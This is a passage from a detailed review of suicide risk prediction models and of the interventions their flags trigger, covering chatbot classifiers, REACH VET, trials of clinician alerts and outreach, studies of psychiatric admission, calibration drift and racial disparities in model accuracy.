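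Ordinary tests of a classifier would not detect this loss. In the earlier example of a chatbot with one million weekly users, the classifier flagged 1,425 of the 1,500 who expressed suicidal planning or intent. If half of the 1,500 stopped writing about suicide because they feared being reported, it would flag about 710. Its measured sensitivity would still be 95%, because the test data would not include the people who stopped. Those people would also miss the mildest intervention, a reply with a crisis line.

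Alerts do not always damage trust. Among the 217 concerned parents, 62% thought the alert had improved their relationship with their child, and 35% saw no effect. For 32%, the alert was the first they had heard of a possible risk. But about a quarter reported that it had reduced their child's trust in them. Nearly a third limited the child's access to a phone or other device, which Burke and colleagues warn may feel like a punishment and discourage the child from speaking up again. Only the parents answered the survey, and their children may disagree with them.

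### When a false positive still needs help

Haghish and colleagues make the best case for worrying less about false positives. They trained a model on a 1992 survey of 11,369 Norwegian adolescents to identify those who said they had ever attempted suicide, using their answers about mental health, personality, family and school. The model's false positives were adolescents who reported no attempt but resembled those who did. Two years later, the researchers checked how many of the false positives now reported a first attempt.

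At a loose cut-off (60% specificity), the false positives were about three times as likely to report a first attempt as the adolescents the model had correctly left unflagged. At a strict cut-off (97.5% specificity), they were about seven times as likely. Based on the survey numbers, roughly 2% of all adolescents with no earlier attempt seem to have reported one over the two years. That would mean about 14% of the false positives at the strict cut-off reported a first attempt, though the estimate is imprecise and 7% would also fit the data. The answers are also more than thirty years old, and about 30% of the adolescents did not take part in the second survey.

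A group with a 14% risk of a first suicide attempt within two years deserves attention, and Haghish and colleagues argue that prevention programmes should include it. The finding applies to models built on problems that persist after the assessment, such as depression and loneliness. It is not evidence that a pupil whose homework set off an alert is at raised risk.

The finding justifies help that would be worth having even if the person never attempted suicide, such as a private conversation with a counsellor, an offer of treatment or a later check-in. One Vancouver counsellor values even false alarms because they give her a reason to meet a student she does not know. The case for telling parents is weaker, since trouble at home may have helped raise the score. The finding does not justify a police visit or a compulsory examination, which make sense only if the danger is immediate. A 14%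 risk spread evenly over two years is about 0.14% in any one week.

### False reassurance and missed cases

A missed case can be worse than no assessment if the result leads people to do less. Teismann and colleagues warn that little usually happens to prevent suicide once a clinician has classed a patient as low risk. Such patients may get no evidence-based treatment, or hardly any follow-up after leaving hospital. In its guideline, NICE tells clinicians in England not to use risk categories to decide whom to treat or discharge.

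The absence of a flag should provide little reassurance. In the worked example of discharged psychiatric patients, the one-year risk of suicide was 0.29% for unflagged patients, compared with 0.5% for patients overall, and more than half of the deaths were in the unflagged group. If the hospitals paid for extra care for flagged patients by ending follow-up calls to everyone else, most of the patients who went on to die by suicide would lose those calls.

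A high-risk label can also keep patients from getting care. According to Teismann and colleagues, clinicians may postpone trauma treatment for these patients, and parts of the mental health system may refuse to take them. A patient who is wrongly flagged can therefore end up with less treatment than if they had not been flagged.

K-12 Dive cites a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union that school surveillance creates a false sense of security. A parent who relies on alerts from monitoring software, or on those that chatbots now offer, may take getting no alerts to mean that a child is well, when the child may have confided somewhere else.

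Detection also does little good if nobody acts on it. Owasso's schools had used Gaggle since 2016 and received 168 harassment alerts in the 2023–24 school year. In 2024, a student there died by suicide after relentless bullying by classmates. Federal investigators found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment.

Chatbots can miss a chance to help even when they detect the danger. NPR reported, for example, on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 and left nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. The chatbot had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her family learned of the conversations only months after her death. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to reach a trained human, and that AI tools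 do not make that connection.

A more accurate classifier might not have changed the outcome, since ChatGPT had already responded to signs of risk. An alert to her parents might have changed it, but she had chosen not to tell them how bad things were, and she might have written less if she had known ChatGPT could contact them. Her mother believes talking to the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. A rule that notified a relative whenever a user wrote about planning suicide would have covered her if her messages were explicit enough, but it would also have covered more than a million other users in a typical week.

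## Do interventions triggered by a risk flag help?

Even a correct flag is useful only if the action it triggers, such as a message, an alert or a hospital admission, reduces suicides or attempts among the people who receive it. Researchers have tested this far less often than the accuracy of flags.

### People treated per event prevented

Suppose clinicians offer help to 1,000 flagged patients, and the flag has a PPV of 6%. Without help, 60 of these patients would have the outcome. If the help lowers that risk by 20%, it prevents 12 events, so the clinicians treat 83 people for each event they prevent. In general:

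people treated per event prevented = 1 / (PPV × relative risk reduction)

The relative risk reduction is the proportion by which the intervention lowers the risk. The PPV should be measured in people who did not receive the intervention, because a successful intervention lowers the PPV of the flag that triggered it.

REACH VET, a programme of the US veterans' health system, shows how many patients may have to be flagged to prevent one death. Its model predicts each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days and flags the top 0.1%. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that this was about 6,800 patients a month in 2021. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (2025) gives the model a PPV of 0.05% for death by suicide. At that rate, three or four of the 6,800 would die by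 suicide within the month, and an intervention that reduced suicide deaths by 20% would prevent less than one of those deaths.

| Flag | Outcome and window | PPV | People treated per event prevented, at a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled machine-learning models | Self-harm, various | 17% | 29 |
| Pooled machine-learning models | Suicide, various | 6% | 83 |
| REACH VET's top 0.1%, before the programme began | Suicide, six months | 0.25% | 2,000 |
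| High-risk category after psychiatric discharge (modelled) | Suicide, one week | 0.15% | 3,300 |
| REACH VET model | Suicide, 30 days | 0.05% | 10,000 |

The two REACH VET rows show that the number of people clinicians must treat to prevent one suicide depends on how long the benefit lasts. That number is about 10,000 if a 20% reduction lasts only a month, compared with about 2,000 if it lasts six months.

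The 20% reduction is an assumption, and it may be too optimistic for young people. *Efficacy of interventions for suicide and self-injury in children and adolescents* (2022) pooled 30 results on self-harm and found a ratio of 0.99 between treated and comparison groups, where 1 means no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.80 to 1.21, and a 20% reduction corresponds to 0.80, its most favourable end.

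The formula also assumes that the intervention works as well for flagged people as for anyone else. In *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, Kessler and colleagues point out that existing treatments do not necessarily help the highest-risk patients most. They propose a model that would instead predict how much a particular treatment would help a particular patient.

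### Offering help directly to flagged people

At level 1, the flagged person receives a message or an offer and can ignore it. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) is the best test of this. The trial randomised 18,882 outpatients at four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. One group continued with their usual care. A second was also offered care management, in which staff reached out to assess risk and help arrange follow-up care. The third was offered online training, with reminders from a coach, in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves.

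*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the trial's protocol, describes a version of the Zelen design. The researchers assigned patients to groups before asking anyone to take part, and did not contact the usual-care group. The trial therefore measured the effect of making the offer to everyone flagged, including those who ignored it. A health system or a chatbot company would need to know this effect because neither can make people accept help.

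Care management made no significant difference to self-harm. Patients offered skills training had significantly more self-harm than those in usual care. Physician's Weekly also reports hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups, for two other definitions of self-harm. For skills training, the hazard ratio was 1.34 for severe self-harm (97.5% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.91) and 1.17 for a broader definition (0.97 to 1.41). Neither is statistically significant alone, but both suggest more self-harm.

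SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes that few patients engaged with the programmes and that all patients had access to specialist care. Low engagement could hide a benefit, but it doesn't explain why self-harm increased. Psychiatric News (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that their findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk". That is fair, since they tested only two low-intensity programmes. But the result undermines the assumption that a mild online intervention is at worst useless, which is tempting for anyone who could send one to millions of people.

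Online treatment has appeared more effective in other trials. *Effects of Digital Psychotherapy on Suicide* (2024) pooled eight results on suicidal thoughts and found that scores improved by about half a standard deviation compared with control groups. The results varied greatly between studies, and a lower score on a questionnaire does not show that fewer people will attempt suicide.

None of the chatbot studies described earlier followed users to see whether a good reply led to fewer attempts.

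### Rerouting conversations and alerting contacts

No study appears to have tested whether moving a user to a more cautious model (level 2) or alerting a contact the user chose (level 3) reduces suicide attempts. The closest evidence on alerts to parents (level 4) is the survey by Burke and colleagues, which did not include a comparison group of families without alerts.

### Alerting a clinician

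Researchers have studied alerts to clinicians more thoroughly. These alerts come closest to level 4, because patients do not choose who sees the flag, although the clinician can usually see their records anyway. The software sends the alert without human review, but a clinician then decides whether to act on it.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* describes what Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) believe to be the first randomised trial of such a system. Their model scored patients as they checked in at neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. At 596 of 7,732 visits, it predicted a risk of at least 2% that the patient would attempt suicide within 30 days. The clinician then saw, at random, either a pop-up that interrupted their work or only an icon in the patient's record.

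Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk at 42% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of visits with only an icon. They recorded an assessment at 22% of the pop-up visits and 4% of the icon visits, compared with 8% of similar visits a year earlier. The icon therefore seems not to have increased the rate of recorded assessments, while the pop-up roughly tripled it.

The trial was too small to test whether the assessments prevented attempts, and clinicians received some form of alert in both randomised groups. Walsh and colleagues found no recorded suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in either group in the 30 days after these visits. The average predicted risk was about 3.3%, which implies roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The alerts can't have prevented them all, because clinicians assessed hardly anyone in the icon group. Either the model greatly overestimated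 the risk in these clinics or the medical centre's records missed events that happened elsewhere.

### REACH VET

REACH VET, which began across the US veterans' health system in 2017, is the largest programme to act on flags from a suicide prediction model. Each month, a coordinator at every facility receives a list of flagged patients and passes it to their clinicians, who review the patients' care and contact them. By December 2018, staff were reaching about 61% of newly flagged patients, up from 32% in March 2017.

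It is hard to tell whether this helped, because the model partly relies on recent suicide attempts and hospital visits. Patients tend to be flagged at a particularly bad time, and many would improve without any programme. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, dealt with this by using a triple-differences design, which makes three comparisons:

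1. They compared each patient's six months before and after the flag. The share of flagged patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points.
2. They compared that fall with the change among patients just below the cut-off, whom the programme did not cover. Their share fell by 4 points, so the flagged patients improved by 6 points more.
3. They ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. Patients who would have been flagged then improved by 4 points more than those just below the cut-off.

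Subtracting 4 points from 6 gives an estimated effect of 2 points. After adjustment for age and sex, the estimate rose to 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 6. This change is surprisingly large given that the groups differed only slightly in age and sex, and it makes the size of the effect doubtful. If anything else changed between the two periods for the highest-risk patients alone, such as the start of another programme, its effect would also be mistaken for that of REACH VET. But McCarthy and colleagues note that closer attention may have led clinicians to document more attempts, which would hide some of the benefit.

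The programme had no detectable effect on deaths. Within six months, 0.28% of flagged patients died by suicide, compared with 0.25% of equivalent patients before the programme. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the analysis to 266,246 observations and up to two years of follow-up. It measured how much more often flagged patients died by suicide than patients just below the cut-off, and compared that difference before and after the programme began.

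| Time after flag | Hazard ratio for suicide associated with REACH VET | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

At face value, the results at 6 and 12 months rule out the 20% reduction assumed above, while the result at 24 months is compatible with it. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference in suicide over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients, so their study could easily have missed a small benefit. They also suggest that the programme may help people who attempt suicide more than those who die by suicide, who tend to be older, more often male and in worse physical health. Both evaluations come largely from researchers at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the programme.

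### Safety planning and follow-up contact

REACH VET asks clinicians, among other things, to write a safety plan with the patient that sets out what to do and whom to contact in a crisis. Among flagged patients who had not had a plan in the previous two years, 17% received one within six months, compared with 13% of equivalent patients before the programme. So even under a national programme, most of these patients did not get one of the main interventions the flag was meant to trigger in that time.

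Safety planning has better support than most responses to a flag. Teismann and colleagues say that early studies provide "clear evidence" that brief safety planning reduces repeat suicide attempts, including when emergency departments do it, though they do not say by how much. They recommend plans that a clinician and patient draw up together. A plan that a chatbot writes by itself might not work as well.

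Safety planning also doesn't need a risk model, since an emergency department can offer it to everyone who arrives after a suicide attempt. About 12% of veterans who come to emergency or urgent care with suicidal thoughts or after an attempt attempt suicide within the next year. If safety planning lowered that risk by 20%, offering it to only about 42 of these patients would prevent one from making an attempt. Mental health services on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk categories with an assessment of each patient's needs and current severity. Teismann and colleagues report that repeat visits for suicide attempts then fell by 35%, although this before-and-after association could have other causes.

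The evidence above is weaker for follow-up contact. Simon and colleagues tested care management that consisted largely of follow-up by secure message, and it did not reduce self-harm. REACH VET also includes outreach, but its evaluators could not separate the effect of contacting patients from the effects of the programme's other parts.

### Which patients benefit from hospital admission?

Psychiatric admission is the standard response when someone comes to an emergency department at high risk of suicide. *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (Ross, Bossarte and colleagues, 2024) examined 196,610 visits by US veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. About 72% led to admission. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of a fatal or nonfatal suicide attempt within 12 months was 11.9% with admission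 and 12.0% without it.

Patients differed widely around this average. For those who had attempted suicide in the past day, admission was associated with a risk of attempting suicide within a year that was 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower, depending on their diagnosis. If admission caused that reduction, hospitals would need to admit 10 to 15 such patients to prevent one from making an attempt in that year. For patients who had only suicidal thoughts, or whose attempt was two to seven days old, there was mostly no association. Ross and colleagues estimate that admission lowered the risk for 28% of patients and raised it for 24%. They calculate that a rule based on these estimates could reduce attempts by 16% and admissions by 13%, but nobody has tested the rule in a trial.

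All of these estimates depend on comparing admitted patients with similar patients who went home. The researchers could adjust only for what was in the records and in data about where patients lived. If two patients look identical in these data, a doctor may admit one because that patient seems more determined to die, which would make admission look less effective than it is. HMP Global Learning Network lists this kind of confounding among the study's acknowledged limitations.

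The same problem affects a statistic that critics of hospitalisation often cite. According to *Beyond risk* (2025), the suicide rate in the first three months after psychiatric discharge is about 100 times the global average, and about 200 times for people admitted because of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Hospitals admit people in crisis, so a high suicide rate after discharge does not prove that admission harmed them. Admission could still do harm, and *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2026) describes how patients may find a stay coercive or traumatic and may lose contact with the people who usually support them.

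Studies of whole populations are also inconclusive. *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden* (2026) cites Danish and Swedish studies in which suicides increased after psychiatric hospitals closed beds, and Finnish and Hong Kong studies that found no increase.

### Involuntary admission when doctors disagree

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) accounts for the fact that doctors admit the patients who worry them most. It studies 16,630 people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom emergency doctors were evaluating for involuntary hospitalisation for the first time. The next available doctor usually takes the case, so which doctor a patient sees depends largely on chance. Doctors' hospitalisation rates range from 64% at the 5th percentile to 93% at the 95th.

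The researchers measured each doctor's tendency to hospitalise from the doctor's other cases, and compared patients who arrived at the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day. When a doctor's tendency was 10 percentage points higher, a patient's chance of hospitalisation was about 8.3 points higher, and their risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months was about 0.08 points higher. Dividing 0.08 by 8.3 gives the effect of hospitalisation itself, which is an increase of about one percentage point in the risk of death.

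This estimate applies only to "judgment calls", the about 43% of patients in the sample whom some of the doctors would hospitalise and others would not. Without hospitalisation, 1.1% of them would have died by suicide or overdose within three months. Hospitalisation nearly doubled that risk, causing one additional death for every 100 such patients hospitalised. It also raised their risk of being charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

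The method works only if the choice of doctor affects patients only through the decision to hospitalise. That is plausible here, because a different team treats patients once they are admitted. The researchers also checked that doctors who hospitalise more people did not see noticeably different patients. They found some reasons why hospitalisation might do harm. It lowered patients' earnings by about $1,100 in the following quarter and led more of them to use homeless shelters, and it did not significantly increase their use of outpatient care.

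The doubling is not a settled finding. The outcome includes accidental overdoses, so the result is not specific to suicide. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, and some alternative analyses gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant. One of these, which counted deaths whether or not the person had spent time in jail, put the increase at 0.7 points. The paper is also preliminary and covers a single county, which hospitalises 78% of the people it evaluates. Where doctors hospitalise fewer people, the borderline patients would probably be more severely ill and might benefit. The study also does not estimate the effect on patients whom every doctor would hospitalise.

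The two studies together don't establish that admission helps immediately after a suicide attempt and does harm in less clear cases. Of the Pittsburgh patients whose admission was a judgment call, 59% had reportedly attempted suicide, and the study does not give the timing of those attempts. Neither study supports admitting people merely because they have suicidal thoughts, which is usually all that a flag from a chat can establish.

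Software that sends police to someone's home would start this process earlier, before a doctor has seen the person. Emanuel and colleagues have some indirect evidence on that stage. In Allegheny County, worried relatives and friends call a hotline, where an official decides whether to authorise an evaluation. If the official does, police take the person to hospital. Calls are also assigned to these officials more or less at random, and individual officials approve between 73% and 95% of them. Using the same method, the researchers estimated that being taken in for evaluation raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 0.6 percentage points. The margin of error was about 3 points in either direction, so the true effect could be a large benefit, a large harm or nothing.

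## Do risk models stay accurate after deployment?

Hospitals and companies usually choose a cut-off using old data and then apply it to new people for years. The best-studied suicide risk models have mostly continued to rank patients well, but their predicted probabilities have been less reliable, especially at the high scores that would trigger action.

### How researchers measure calibration

Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the share of people who had the outcome. OxSATS failed this check in Oxford, where deaths were only 57% of the number predicted. A model can pass the check and still overestimate risk for some patients while underestimating it for others.

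The calibration slope helps to find such errors. Researchers fit this equation to new data:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds predicted by the model

If the slope b is 1 and the intercept a is 0, the predictions are right on average at every level of risk. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, so the gap in risk between high-scoring and low-scoring patients is smaller than the model predicts.

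The model that Walsh and colleagues ran live at Vanderbilt had a calibration slope of 0.19 and an intercept of −5.5 for suicide attempts within 30 days. With those values, patients with a predicted risk of 1% had an actual risk of about 0.17%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 0.27%. A tenfold increase in predicted risk therefore corresponded to an increase of just over half in actual risk.

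A calibration plot gives the most detail about how well predicted risks match observed outcomes. Researchers group people by predicted risk and plot the share of each group that had the outcome against the group's average prediction. Points below the diagonal mean the model overestimated risk. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that only nine of 29 external validations reported any measure of calibration.

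### Why calibration drifts

Calibration drift can begin in several places:

1. **The people change.** A clinic opens to a younger population, or a health system starts to score people who have never seen a therapist.
2. **The base rate changes.** Suicide becomes more or less common among people whose records look the same.
3. **The records change.** US health systems adopted new diagnosis codes in October 2015. When Vanderbilt researchers checked coded suicide attempts against patients' notes, they confirmed 58% under the old codes and more than 90% under the new ones.
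4. **Care changes.** Better follow-up lowers the risk that a given history carries.
5. **The model changes.** A developer retrains it, or replaces a language model on which it depends.

Suppose the hospitals in the first worked example discharge 40,000 psychiatric inpatients, but the base rate of suicide within one year falls from 0.5% to 0.25% for a reason that does not appear in the records. The flag still has a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%.

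| | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides within a year | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms | 1,990 | 1,995 |
| All flags | 2,080 | 2,040 |
| PPV | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The PPV halves, but the number of alerts falls by only 2%, because nearly all of them were already false alarms. Staff who monitored only the number of alerts would not notice the problem, and the AUROC would stay the same. Checking calibration-in-the-large would reveal it, because a model that was well calibrated before would still predict 200 deaths.

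A change in who comes to the hospital can reduce the number of alerts without changing the PPV. If half of the patients the model would have flagged went elsewhere, the number of alerts would halve and the PPV would stay at 4.3%.

Some programmes flag a fixed percentage of patients. Each month, REACH VET flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, so the number of alerts depends on how many patients there are and not on how high their risk is. If suicide became rarer, the programme would flag just as many people, but its PPV would fall.

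### Accuracy over time

*Stability of Suicide Risk Prediction Models During Changes in Health Care Delivery* (Simon, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) tested a model built on visits from 2009 to mid-2015. The researchers applied it to about 13.1 million mental health visits from late 2015 to 2019, while the health systems were introducing suicide prevention programmes. The AUROC for fatal or non-fatal self-harm within 90 days was between 0.840 and 0.849, compared with 0.851 originally, and calibration was similar. New models that the researchers built for each year did no better than the old one.

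That is good evidence of stability, but the data end before the pandemic moved many appointments to video and telephone. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* covers some of that period, for patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids. The AUROC for suicide-related outcomes over three months was 0.854 in a 2016–18 cohort and 0.851 in a 2019–21 cohort. The later cohort includes more than a year before the pandemic, so this is only a partial test of the change to remote care.

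Models of suicide death have held up less well than models of attempts. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* applied the four 2018 models to visits from 2014 to 2017 in the same seven health systems. The last two columns below cover visits that scored above the original 99.5th percentile.

| Outcome within 90 days, and type of visit | Original AUROC | Later AUROC | Predicted risk, top scores | Observed risk, top scores |
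|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt, mental health specialist | 0.851 | 0.862 | 17.4% | 12.0% |
| Attempt, general medical | 0.853 | 0.864 | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| Death, mental health specialist | 0.861 | 0.806 | 0.84% | 0.48% |
| Death, general medical | 0.833 | 0.804 | 0.50% | 0.13% |

The researchers describe the models as well calibrated. Predicted and observed risks were close for most visits, but not for those with the highest scores.

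The score cut-off that had originally flagged the top 5% of general medical visits also now flagged about 7%, so a clinic using it would have received roughly 40% more alerts. For visits to mental health specialists, the PPV for suicide death at the original top-5% cut-off was 0.14%, about half the 0.3% in the original test.

### Accuracy in new places

The Vanderbilt model lost much of its accuracy between development and live use. Its AUROC was 0.90 in the research data, where one person in five had attempted suicide, and 0.80 across the medical centre. Within the centre, it was 0.84 in the adult hospital, 0.70 in the emergency department and 0.54 in psychiatric settings, which is little better than chance. Walsh and colleagues suggest that psychiatric patients were harder to tell apart because they shared many risk factors, and that treatment for suicidal thoughts weakened the link between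 a patient's risk and what later happened. Even in the highest-scoring group across the centre, about one prediction in 271 was followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days.

*Validation of a Multivariable Model to Predict Suicide Attempt* (2024) tested an existing model on a different kind of appointment, the first at which a person seeks outpatient mental health care. Across 1.6 million such appointments, the AUROC for predicting an attempt within 90 days was 0.77. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.12 percentage points, which is large given that an attempt followed only 0.17% of appointments. An error of that size could make a fixed probability threshold badly wrong even if the ranking remained useful.

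A method for building models may also transfer to new settings better than a finished model. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* (Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues, 2020) tested one such method in five independent US health systems. For 1.9 million patients followed for more than a year, Spittal and colleagues list a sensitivity of 36%, a specificity of 90% and a PPV of 3.6% for self-harm. These pooled figures show that the approach finds some signal in several systems, but they don't establish that a hospital could trust the probabilities from another hospital's model.

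OxMIS, the model for people with severe mental illness, had good overall calibration in both of its external validations. But 26 of the 29 external validations in the review by Seyedsalehi and colleagues used US data, so there is little evidence about how most models perform outside the US.

### The 2025 revision of REACH VET

The first REACH VET model was based on research on records from 2009 to 2011 and used 61 predictors. REACH VET 2.0 replaced it in June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new model uses 650 predictors, drawn from data on more than 7 million veterans observed between 2016 and 2019, and that it finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups.

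Fairness was one reason for public pressure on the programme. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) describes a 2024 investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation, which found that the old model gave extra weight to divorced or widowed men but not to any group of women. The old model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide risk among women veterans. The new model includes these two factors and drops race and ethnicity.

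The model's training data were already more than five years old when it was deployed. Work by Simon and colleagues suggests that such a delay doesn't necessarily make a model worse at ranking patients by risk. Their work provides less evidence about whether the predicted probabilities still match observed rates.

### One cut-off for different racial and ethnic groups

A model that is accurate on average can still predict poorly for a smaller group. Coley's team (2021) examined this using almost 14 million outpatient mental health visits in seven US health systems. They used half of the patients to build models that predict suicide within 90 days and the other half to test them. A logistic regression model had an AUROC of 0.83 for White patients, 0.64 for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, and 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

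At a cut-off at the 90th percentile of risk, the model flagged 62% of the visits that preceded a White patient's suicide and 10% of those that preceded a Black patient's. If it also flagged about 10% of Black patients' other visits, a flag would be no better for them than choosing visits at random (an LR+ of about 1). The 10% is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0% to 23%) because the whole dataset contained only 65 visits by Black patients that preceded a suicide. Even 23% is far below the 62% for White patients.

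Using the same cut-off for everyone would therefore direct help towards White patients and miss most of the Black patients who die by suicide. A lower cut-off for Black patients would catch more of them, but would mostly add false alarms as long as the model ranks their risk poorly. Their recorded suicide rate was also about a fifth of the White rate (0.56 against 2.65 per 10,000 visits), so even if a flag raised the odds of suicide by the same factor in both groups, its PPV would be about a fifth as high for Black patients.

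The records may be part of the cause. Psychiatric News (2021) mentions that officials may misclassify suicides as accidents, and quotes the researchers' warning that a model less helpful to underserved groups "will widen this care gap". People who face barriers to mental health care also have fewer recorded diagnoses and prescriptions for a model to use. Removing race from the predictors, as REACH VET 2.0 does, would not supply that missing information.

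Other models have done better. *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (Medical Xpress, 2021), a reprinted press release from the health system Kaiser Permanente, reports that an audit of Kaiser's suicide-attempt model in Washington State found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits*, which used data from 2.1 million visits, reports that models of suicide within 90 days performed similarly across racial and ethnic groups. At Vanderbilt, a high score was followed by an attempt about twice as often for Black patients as for White patients (one in 176 against one in 373), although only 18 Black patients had a recorded attempt.

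In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two published models at an Indian Health Service unit in the Southwest. They expected both to lose accuracy, partly because suicide is more concentrated among young people in American Indian communities than in the country as a whole. The Vanderbilt model did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.68 for attempts within 90 days. A primary care model from the research network behind the 2018 models reached 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the unit's existing screening.

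The AUROC overstates that model's advantage in practice. At a cut-off that found about 35% of the visits before a suicide attempt, staff would have had to evaluate 50 flagged visits to find one true case, compared with 39 under the existing screening, which found a similar share. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither was clearly better at that point. The model's benefit was that staff could lower its cut-off to find more cases, which the screening did not allow.

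These studies give little basis for predicting which groups a given model will work poorly for. Whoever deploys a model has to check its accuracy in each group separately, and small groups may have too few outcomes for the check to be reliable.

### When successful help looks like a false alarm

A model's errors become harder to count once staff act on its flags. Suppose a hospital offers help to everyone whose predicted risk of a suicide attempt within a year is above 5%. The flagged patients include 1,000 with similar records and a true risk of 6%, so 60 would attempt suicide without help. The help prevents half of these attempts, so 30 still occur.

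The hospital's records then show 30 attempts and 970 apparent false alarms, but 30 of those 970 patients would have attempted suicide without help. A model retrained on these records would give similar patients a 3% risk, below the cut-off. The next year nobody offers them help, and 60 attempt suicide. Even a programme that prevented only 20% of attempts would lower the recorded risk to 4.8% and cause the same mistake.

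When help prevents suicidal behaviour among flagged patients, a model trained on their records can underestimate their risk, and more effective help creates a larger bias. REACH VET 2.0 was trained partly on data from years when the original programme was already running. Evaluators found no detectable effect of that programme on deaths, so the bias in a model of suicide death is probably small. More thorough recording of attempts among flagged patients can have the opposite effect, making their risk appear higher.

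Walsh and colleagues recommend that future models include the interventions themselves, and they point to counterfactual prediction. Such a model estimates what would happen to a patient under a stated course of action, such as no outreach in the next 90 days. One way to build it is to learn from flagged people who received no outreach and to give extra weight to those who resemble the people who did:

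1. Take 100 flagged patients with similar records, of whom 80 received a call and 20 did not.
2. Count each of the 20 five times, so that they stand in for all 100.
3. If two of the 20 attempted suicide, estimate that ten of the 100 would have done so without calls.

The estimate is right only if the two groups were alike. If nurses called the patients who worried them most, the other 20 were at lower risk and the true number is higher than ten. The method also works only if some flagged people go without help. McCarthy reports that REACH VET staff attempted to contact 43% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99% in September 2021, by which time almost no one was left for comparison.

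A simpler approach is to include outreach as a predictor and estimate risk with it set to "none", but this relies on the same assumptions. Randomising outreach avoids the first assumption. A health system that cannot reach everyone could draw lots for who gets the first calls, and outcomes among those still waiting would show the risk without help. The large outreach trial described earlier created such a group by leaving some flagged patients in usual care. It would be much harder to defend withholding help that staff could easily give just to keep outreach from affecting the data.

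### Why chatbots may drift faster

A hospital model may stay the same for years, but chatbot companies replace their models often. A new version may respond differently to a crisis, as happened in tests by Nepal's team. It also changes what users write, so a separate classifier can lose accuracy even if nobody has altered it.

Small losses in specificity matter at this scale. In the earlier example of a million weekly users, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity had a PPV of 59% for expressed planning or intent. If an update lowered specificity to 99.8%, false flags would double to about 2,000 a week and the PPV would fall to 42%.

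A model's accuracy can also change because its users change. When a chatbot becomes popular for homework or fiction, more people mention suicide for reasons other than distress, so a smaller share of the messages that look suspicious come from people at risk. Slang also changes, and some users choose words they expect the software to miss, as students do with school monitoring. These changes in language are hard to detect because missed messages produce no alert, so a drop in flags could mean that fewer users are in distress or that the model is missing more of them.

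Chatbot companies have an advantage over hospitals because their reviewers can check a flag within days. The feedback problem is also weaker for them, because a good reply does not change the message that prompted it. This no longer holds if a company trains its classifier on what users do later.

### Recalibration and monitoring

The simplest correction for a miscalibrated model is to shift every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. This would fix the example in which the suicide rate halved. Logistic recalibration also corrects the slope. Walsh and colleagues fitted such a correction to their first five months of outcomes and applied it to the next five, where a standard statistical test no longer detected miscalibration. Isotonic regression is more flexible, since it allows any correction that keeps patients in the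 same order of risk, but it needs more data. Seyedsalehi and colleagues note that it improved the Vanderbilt model's calibration at another centre.

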